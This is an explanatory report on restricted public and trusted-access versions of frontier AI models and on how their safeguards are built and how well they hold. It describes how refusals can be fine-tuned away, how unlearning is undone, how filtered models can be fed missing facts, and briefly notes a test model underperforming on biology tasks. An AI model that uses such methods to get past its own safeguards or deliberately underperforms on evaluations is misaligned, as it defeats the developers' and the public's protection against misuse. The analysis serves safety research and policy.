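# Restricted public versions of more capable AI models: how they are made, how well the restrictions hold, and what they mean for oversight

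## One model, several versions

AI developers now often offer one model in several versions. The public version restricts what users can get from it. Vetted customers may receive a version with some of those restrictions lifted, and the developer keeps other versions for its own staff and testers. This practice spread in 2026, as large language models (AI systems that write text and computer code on request) became so good at breaking into software that their developers judged the full abilities unsafe for general release.

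The clearest example is from 9 June 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the pair, describes them as "two configurations" of one new model. They differ in a set of filters that detect certain subjects and intervene. In June, a member of the public using Fable 5 was therefore using the most capable model Anthropic had trained, with access to part of it blocked.

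### Abilities a model has and abilities it shows

A language model consists of its weights, a vast collection of numbers that the developer sets by training, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. This procedure calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. The model's abilities, from Portuguese grammar to finding a bug in a browser, depend on the weights, so two versions with the same weights have the same underlying abilities, even if the developer gives them different names.

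Training has two broad stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Predicting a virology textbook or a bug report well requires something that works like knowledge of virology or bugs, so the model develops such abilities without anyone selecting them individually. The pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for the answers that graders prefer, and also teaches it to refuse. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through pretraining and post-training once, as a single model. Anthropic pretrained it on web text, other datasets and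 material generated by other models, then post-trained it towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

Refusal training aims to make a refusal more probable than an answer after a harmful request. It doesn't require the model to forget anything, so the weights can still encode everything the answer would have drawn on. Developers also have reason to leave that knowledge in place, because repairing a memory error takes much the same understanding as exploiting one. A model can therefore have an ability that it declines to use, and later training can bring that ability out again.

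OpenAI did this deliberately when it built GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.5 model for security specialists. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained this version mainly to be "more permissive" on security tasks and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The company did not expect the first preview to beat the ordinary version on every security test. On that account, GPT-5.5 already had most of the skill, and the extra training changed how readily the model would use it.

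A developer can also restrict a model from outside, without changing its weights. This is usually done with a classifier, a separate AI system that judges whether a request or an answer is potentially harmful and can block it. When one of Fable 5's classifiers is triggered, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A model's safety layer is everything a developer adds to limit what users can get from it, including trained refusals and outside filters. The underlying model is the model as trained, before any filters or access rules are added.

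### How a public version relates to a stronger one

| Relation | Example | What the versions share | What differs | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different filters | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | All weights, and so all underlying abilities and all trained refusals | Fable 5 has extra classifiers, chiefly for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry; Mythos 5 runs with some of them lifted | Fable 5: anyone. Mythos 5: vetted partners |
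| Related weights, trained to refuse more or less | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Roughly the same level of security skill | Willingness to carry out security tasks; stricter identity checks and account controls for the Cyber version | GPT-5.5: anyone. GPT-5.5-Cyber: selected defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview |
| Weaker model released, stronger one held back | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview | The developer and its general methods | The abilities themselves | Opus 4.8: anyone. Mythos Preview: selected partners |

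These arrangements differ most when a restriction fails. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so someone who gets past every filter on Fable 5 gets the abilities of Mythos 5, while someone who talks Opus 4.8 out of a refusal gets at most what Opus 4.8 can do. That gap is wide for security work. In one pre-release test, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in Firefox 147 and asked them to build working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, without Firefox's other defences in place. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. When the filters work, a Fable 5 user who tries the same thing gets roughly the Opus result.

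On most other subjects the two versions hardly differ. Anthropic's launch announcement reported that, in early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable's performance in those sessions was effectively equal to that of Mythos 5. Both versions had the same price at launch, but only vetted users could use Mythos 5, the less restricted one.

OpenAI's May 2026 scheme varied both the safeguards and the model. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders who passed the checks of a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber got the same model with fewer refusals from its classifiers. Only the highest access tier used a different model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI does not specify how much of the weights the additional training altered. In OpenAI's sample requests, the default GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit for a published flaw in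 web software and offered defensive help instead, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead with the live test. OpenAI picked these examples itself and gave no success or refusal rates, so they show what it intended each version to allow but not how consistently the models behave that way.

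The simplest method is to withhold the stronger model from the public. It is also the safest in one respect, because no wording of a request can draw out an ability that the public model lacks. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026, when it reserved Mythos Preview for partners and offered the weaker Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8 to everyone. A developer can go further and keep the stronger model entirely inside the company. Either way, ordinary users can't use the better model for any of their work, though the great majority of it is harmless.

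### Helpful-only, trusted-access and general-access versions

Besides the versions it sells, the developer has one that customers never see. Reports on AI safety often confuse this version with the one for vetted users.

The general-access version, such as Fable 5, has the full set of safeguards, with refusals trained into the weights and filters around them. The trusted-access version, such as Mythos 5, keeps the trained refusals but has fewer filters. The helpful-only version is not trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers use it to find out how dangerous a model could be at worst, because when a model refuses a test question, they can't tell whether it could have answered.

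Mythos 5 still refuses harmful requests. Anthropic tested both of its new versions with harmful requests from sixteen policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5 without its deployment-time filters gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Similar results make sense because the test covered many more subjects than Fable's extra filters do, and on the rest both versions rely on the same trained behaviour.

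Anthropic's wording blurs the distinction. Its *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". But its summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards". It also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. These statements are consistent only if "no safeguards" means, for Mythos 5.1, that no filters are applied at the time of use. A test score labelled "without safeguards" may therefore come from a model that still refuses some requests, and may understate what the weights could do.

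Even the helpful-only version is an imperfect measure of those abilities. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its expert trials on biological and chemical weapons with a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training. It did not directly compare this version with the finished Mythos 5, but expected the relevant abilities to be "broadly similar". Testers also noticed that the helpful-only version considered refusing, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

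Trusted access takes several forms. At the June launch, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for its security partners. It also planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. Some customers can use the less restricted version only through a finished product. Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws and proposes repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1. It is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, but those customers cannot send their own prompts to Mythos 5.1.

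### From GPT-2 to Fable 5.2

Developers held back some of their models' abilities before any of these products existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It published a small version first, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. This staged release delayed access for everyone, whereas the schemes of 2026 give some people more access than others and set no end date for the restrictions on the public version.

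Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, reporting a "striking leap" in test scores over its earlier models. Because the model had a new ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help, the company gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for security defenders and providers of critical software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts their number at about 150 organisations. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May.

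Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient. The new model was at least as capable as the one the company had held back, and it did slightly better on most of Anthropic's security tests. The case for releasing it rested on the new filters, which Anthropic had deliberately set to catch some harmless requests so that it could launch sooner. Later in June, a US government directive forced the company to temporarily suspend both versions.

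The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September, again with identical weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) called them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reduced how often its filters interrupted users, a frequent complaint among developers. Anthropic also began letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but continued to block riskier security work.

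Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replaced them on 9 November at a lower price. The two are again one underlying model with two sets of guardrails, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). By then organisations could apply for Mythos through two standing programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic had recently enlarged both, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

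OpenAI appears to have continued its specialised version in its next generation of models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Mythos 5.2 with a model called GPT-6 Cyber on a security test and with GPT-6 Astra on general tests. The security scores, 76.3% and 61%, do not support a ranking because the two companies used different tasks. The table lists only general scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so it doesn't show whether Google has a separate version for security work.

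### Why developers divide access

Both companies justify the tiers by pointing out that the same skills serve defenders and attackers. A security team may need to run a working exploit against its own system to check that a repair worked, and that exploit would work equally well for an attacker. Biology has similar cases. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells, and found that it outperformed specialised protein models. The company warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

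In such dual-use cases, developers can tell little about a request's purpose from its wording, so a single rule for everyone must either turn away defenders or help attackers. Tiered access avoids this by judging the person as well as the request, and OpenAI describes Trusted Access for Cyber as a framework based on identity and trust. The argument for tiered access is strong in security and biology, where developers can name the professions that need the blocked skills and check who belongs to them. The protection this gives depends on those checks and on whether the filters stop the people who fail them.

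The argument does not explain everything that Fable 5 restricts. Its classifiers also screen for distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, and for work on building frontier language models. Anthropic says it restricts model-building because it is concerned about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so these filters also protect a commercial interest.

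## Refusals and abilities changed inside the model

Developers train some of a public model's limits into its weights, so these limits still apply when the developer lifts the filters outside the model. How much protection they give depends on what the training changed. If it only taught the model to refuse, a fairly small amount of further training can undo that. If the model never gained the restricted ability, an attacker has to supply it.

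### How refusal training works

Refusal training begins with a written policy on what the model should decline. The developer collects requests that break the policy and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a novelist's question about how a poison works. Without the harmless requests, the model would learn to refuse almost anything that sounds dangerous.

In supervised fine-tuning, each request comes with a sample answer: a refusal if the request is harmful, a helpful reply if it isn't. The training software calculates how probable the model makes each token of that answer and combines the results into a single number, the loss:

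L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is token number t of the sample answer. The loss is high when the model gives the sample answer a low probability. The software calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Each adjustment, made on one batch of examples, is a training step. After enough steps, a refusal becomes the most probable reply to the harmful requests in the training set and to many others like them.

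Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model now writes its own answers, and a grader, often another AI system that is given the policy, scores them. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from their starting values. This keeps the change small and prevents the model from losing its other skills during this training.

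To see why this procedure can leave the model's knowledge in place, split the probability of a harmful answer into two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(model starts to comply) × P(harmful answer, once it has started)

The second factor depends on the model's ability, because a model that knows no virology will write a useless answer even if it is willing to help. Refusal training can succeed by shrinking only the first factor, the chance that the model starts to comply. Suppose a model starts to comply with 95% of harmful requests before training and 0.1% afterwards. Harmful answers are then 950 times rarer, even if the answers it does start are as good as before. Real training also changes the second factor a little, so the split is a simplification, but it explains why a model can refuse almost every harmful request and still have nearly all of its former knowledge.

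A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little further training on a related task brings the hidden ability back.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successor

OpenAI's security models are a test of this account, because the company trained them to refuse less. Only the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May 2026, was trained mainly to be more permissive. In June OpenAI released an update that it called "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, followed on 10 August. OpenAI built it on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it both to refuse less and to do better at specialised work, such as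 finding unknown flaws and chaining several of them into one attack.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates for an internal test made up of requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights on a computer.

| Version | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all its safeguards | 1.5% |
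| GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, without the outside filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the resistance to these requests came from training. The requests involved riskier kinds of security work. OpenAI says that on more routine tasks the outside filters do block legitimate defenders, and that removing them helps. The table also shows that training a model to be more permissive doesn't eliminate refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber still turned down more than four in ten requests, and security researchers complained about it.

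The effect on skill was much smaller and went in both directions. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and on a test of finding serious new flaws in open-source software. It did worse than Sol on a test that also graded the written report, and OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI rated both models' cybersecurity risk as "High", which is below "Critical".

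The extra training raised the completion rate from 2% to 95% and left the two models close in skill. This is what one would expect if the general model already had the abilities and its refusals kept it from using them. The evidence is limited because OpenAI wrote and ran the completion test, which measures whether a model responded to a request, not whether the response worked. Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on the skill tests may also come from refusing less often, because a model that refuses part of a task scores as if it had failed.

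### What people who hold the weights can undo

Only OpenAI can retrain GPT-5.5 in this way, because it keeps the weights on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and can't put a filter around a downloaded copy, monitor its use or recall it. Any protection has to be in the weights themselves, which anyone with a copy can change.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it studied how far such changes could go. Earlier releases by other companies had mostly reported how often the published model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that such tests measure the wrong model, since a determined attacker would alter the published one first. They therefore altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models themselves,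 trying to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on each of the two subjects while giving it access to web browsing. They used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few outsiders could match.

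Wallace and colleagues report that mild tuning was enough to remove gpt-oss's refusals, although OpenAI had trained the model extensively to refuse, using its latest safety methods. After the extra training, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its score on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers also note that "uncensored" versions of many other open-weight models were already in circulation.

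One biology test shows the difference between willingness and ability. It required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20%. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored higher than the experts. Some of that gain came from new skill, but the zero was almost no guide to what the weights contained.

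To judge how much danger the retrained model added, Wallace and colleagues compared it with four models that people could already use. Three were open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fourth was OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests, but the ordinary version for the cybersecurity tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

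| Subject | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the rest; about equal on average in tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin | Better at long written answers, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
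| Cybersecurity | Worse on every test where o3 scored above zero | Not tested | No human scores, though the team expected a professional to solve most tasks |

The cybersecurity training had very little effect. The original gpt-oss had never refused on those tests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose only within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, which a model must break into step by step, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, not from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live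 system would probably attract attention long before reaching that number.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level in either subject, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The company released the model.

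OpenAI's reasoning for releasing gpt-oss depended partly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. By this argument, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody if another open-weight model scores about as well, and on most of the biology tests such a model existed. But every developer can use the same argument in turn, so a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say that developers should weigh absolute risk as well. They also acknowledge that their attack may not have brought out gpt-oss's full abilities, because they used little training data and simple tools. They did not retrain the rival models, so they underestimated those too.

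The study's reassuring finding, about abilities, has become outdated faster than its finding about refusals. In August 2025, no model in the study could get through a simulated network unaided. Less than a year later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's findings in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The two simulations differ, but the improvement is too large for that to explain much of it. Opus 5 is a closed model, so outsiders can't remove its refusals, but O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tend to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that is still roughly true, models with comparable skills will be available for download by the middle of 2027, and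 their trained refusals will be as easy to remove as those of gpt-oss.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, so customers can change the weights without having access to them. The developer has more control over this model than over a downloaded one, because it can inspect the training examples and keep running its filters after fine-tuning. Inspecting the examples is not enough, though, because earlier studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that training on harmless text can also weaken a model's safeguards.

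### Unlearning and how quickly it comes undone

Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a particular subject while keeping everything else. One of the strongest methods is circuit breaking. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. Circuit breaking trains small sets of extra weights at several layers. These weights are meant to leave the activations unchanged on harmless text, but to turn them at right angles to their original direction on text about the unwanted subject, so that later layers cannot use them.

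This method works well in ordinary use. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to models they had trained themselves, the models did badly on questions related to biological weapons and lost little general knowledge. A variant adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it. The variant performed about as well overall and resisted some hostile prompts better.

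Further training can quickly undo these changes. Reviewing earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues found that people could consistently reverse the effects of existing methods within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen. In their own tests, circuit breaking soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Those articles could hardly have taught the model the answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights, and circuit breaking had only blocked them. A company could therefore remove the safeguard by accident when fine-tuning the model on its own documents.

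Attempts to make unlearning more durable have had drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues left out one method designed to resist tampering because it was expensive and delicate to train. Others had found that it still resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Alternatively, a developer can keep the model from learning the subject by removing dangerous material from its pretraining data, which is the source of most of what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this approach. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design but differed in how much biology the team had filtered out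 of the data.

To limit the computing power needed to filter hundreds of millions of documents, the team first searched each one for words from a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two such words and were kept without further checks. In the more careful version of the filter, a small classifier then chose which of the remaining documents to delete. The stricter version deleted all of them, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

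The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score well on it without knowing the facts, because always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The team therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent loss.

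The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the missing subject. Training ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, over ten times as much as models treated with the best unlearning methods. Training on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

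It is less clear how much this improves safety. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred can run several thousand more at little cost. They expect the training data to be the real obstacle. Their collection held 24,453 documents, and its original makers had spent over $200,000 on it and the associated tests. Assembling a collection that taught someone to make an actual weapon would take rarer expertise. The team says it is an open question whether this would stop a well-funded group.

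A simpler way around the filter is to give the model the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they had lost the facts but kept the general ability to read a passage and reason from it. A model with a search tool could fetch the passage by itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract in this way, since circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied facts.

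O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that someone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing where a capable model would combine many papers and adapt them to a particular laboratory, which a novice with a search engine couldn't do. The models in the study were too weak to test this. They had no training as assistants, and the team stopped improving them once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions.

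For a company that keeps its weights private, the same weakness could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that such a company could leave the sensitive facts out of the weights and store them in a database that only trusted users' sessions can search. The public and trusted-access versions would then share weights that don't contain the material, so a person who got past the public version's filters would not find it there. By contrast, the weights shared by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contain everything that the filters are supposed to withhold.

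OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that mild filtering may accomplish nothing. The company removed some hazardous material from the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount of biology. With refusals removed from both, the two did about equally well on the biology tests. A model can still learn a subject from half the material, so this result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything it could find on the subject.

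How well filtering works also seems to depend on what the developer wants to remove. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. They also tried a more aggressive approach, teaching the model false biology, and found no gain. Training on deliberately corrupted papers often raised the model's score on questions about real biology.

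### Removable parts and smaller copies

Filtering removes facts that some vetted specialists, such as virologists, need. To serve both them and the public, a developer would have to pay to pretrain a second model that includes those facts. One proposed solution is to confine the risky knowledge to a separate group of weights. During training, the software updates the main weights when the text is ordinary, and only the separate group when the text covers the risky subject. The developer can then delete that group to make the public version and keep it for the trusted-access version.

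If the separation were complete, the public version would be like a filtered model, with no hidden knowledge for an attacker to revive. But like filtering, this approach depends on sorting the text correctly, because any risky document the sorting misses will train the main weights. The main weights can also learn risky knowledge from related subjects, since ordinary papers about harmless viruses contain much of what a model needs to understand a dangerous one. Anthropic and OpenAI did not describe using this approach in any of the paired products they sold in 2026.

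A developer can also get a second model without repeating the full pretraining by distilling its large model into a smaller one. The new model starts from random weights and learns only from the large model's answers, so it has little chance to learn a subject those answers leave out. Unlearning, by contrast, leaves the original weights largely in place. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept in which Lee and colleagues distilled models using filtered data and got robust results. However, the models in that study had at most 500 million weights and were tested against no more than 500 steps of retraining. The public would also get a smaller and generally weaker model, so a developer that wants to sell its best work has little reason to use this method.

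### Claude Opus 4.7 and the trouble with removing hacking skill

Most of the published experiments on leaving knowledge out of a model are about biology. In 2026 developers were at least as worried about hacking, but the only evidence on hacking from a leading commercial model comes from Anthropic. In April, a week after announcing that it would restrict Mythos Preview, the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* mentions in a parenthesis that during training the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities, but it doesn't say what the efforts were or whether they worked.

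The test scores are compatible with some success. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's blog review of the model's system card, gives the following figures for Opus 4.7, its predecessor and the stronger model that Anthropic held back.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full attack | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
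| Firefox 147, partial progress | 22.8% | 45.2% | Not given |

Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 in most other respects. Anthropic described notable gains in software engineering, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported that its accuracy on a document-reasoning test rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. Flat security scores alongside these gains could mean that the reduction worked, but they could also be due to chance variation between two neighbouring versions. Cybench scores had almost no room to improve, and partial successes on the Firefox test doubled. To find out whether the reduction worked, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the experiment, and it has published no such comparison. It also hasn't reported whether a little fine-tuning brings the skill back, so the scores don't show whether the ability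 is missing or suppressed.

Anthropic described a more modest policy for later models. It "intentionally avoided training" Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and had done the same with Opus 4.8, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The rate of full success on the Firefox test still rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model's greater general capability.

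The absence of special training may still have made some difference. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which a model has to find flaws in open-source programs and then exploit them, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. But Opus 5 produced only 4 complete attacks, against 13 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132, while Opus 4.8 had produced 2. So Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Mythos 5 is also stronger in other fields, though, and Anthropic hasn't said how much security training it received, so no one outside the company can tell how much of the gap comes from the special training Opus 5 didn't get.

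The UK AI Security Institute found an even smaller gap. It tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The results probably differ because the tests reward different skills. Anthropic's tests require new attacks on well-defended software such as browsers. The institute's networks contain outdated programs, configuration errors and reused passwords, and a model gets through them mainly by persisting and keeping track of many steps. gpt-oss had lacked these general skills a year earlier, and every developer is trying to improve them.

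The methods that worked in biology are therefore poorly suited to hacking. A filter can delete papers on a particular group of viruses and leave the rest of science almost intact. But attacking software largely requires knowing how programs work and fail, and a model without that knowledge would be a bad programmer. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 reflect this. The company did not rely on having left the training out, and surrounded the model with outside filters much like those on Fable 5, though it let all users search source code for flaws.

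The table compares the three main methods of changing a model from the inside. The entries on unlearning and filtering are based mostly on biology experiments with small models.

| Method | What stays in the weights | What an attacker would need | Harmless ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nearly all the knowledge and skill | The weights, or permission to fine-tune them, and a modest amount of further training; OpenAI brought refusals on gpt-oss close to 0% | Little skill, but the model turns down some legitimate requests, especially in security work |
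| Unlearning | Much of the knowledge, in a form the model can't readily use | The weights and between a few dozen and several hundred training steps; for circuit breaking, unrelated text was enough | Little with circuit breaking; some other methods harm fluency and unrelated abilities |
| Filtering of pretraining data | Few of the deleted facts, but the general ability to understand and apply them | The facts themselves, either in the prompt or as a large training collection; filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps | No apparent loss on general tests, but legitimate specialists lose the deleted facts too; for hacking, a thorough filter would probably damage programming |

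## Filters that hand risky requests to a weaker model

Training the hacking skill out of a model would probably also make it a worse programmer. Anthropic left that skill in Fable 5's weights and relied on filters that check each conversation as it happens and can pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

### One request, step by step

A developer might use Fable 5 to fix a program that crashes when it opens damaged files, and after an hour of ordinary debugging, ask for proof that an attacker could use the crash to take over the computer. A defender might want that proof to decide how urgent the repair is, but an attacker could use it in an attack.

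Fable 5 starts processing this request like any other. A probe, which is a small and cheap detector, reads the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, for signs of hacking. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes the probe as the first of two stages in the cybersecurity filter, and it screens all traffic. In its simplest form, a probe calculates a score:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

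Here h₁ to hₙ are activations, and the numbers w₁ to wₙ and b come from training the probe on labelled conversations. A score above a chosen threshold marks the conversation as suspicious. Calculating the score takes almost no extra computation, because Fable 5 produces the activations anyway.

Suspicious conversations go to the second stage, a classifier that is itself a language model. It takes far more compute to run than the probe, but it can use the whole conversation as context. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

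Using two stages reduces both computation and wrongful blocks. Suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless requests, the classifier wrongly confirms 2% of those, and a block requires both. The filter then blocks 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of harmless requests, and the classifier, which uses more computation than the probe, runs on only about one request in twenty. But a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so the probe has to be sensitive, even if it flags many harmless requests.

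A probe also works on only one model, because it depends on that model's activations. When Anthropic invited the public to attack similar defences on Opus 4.8, it reused Fable 5's classifier but had to train a new probe.

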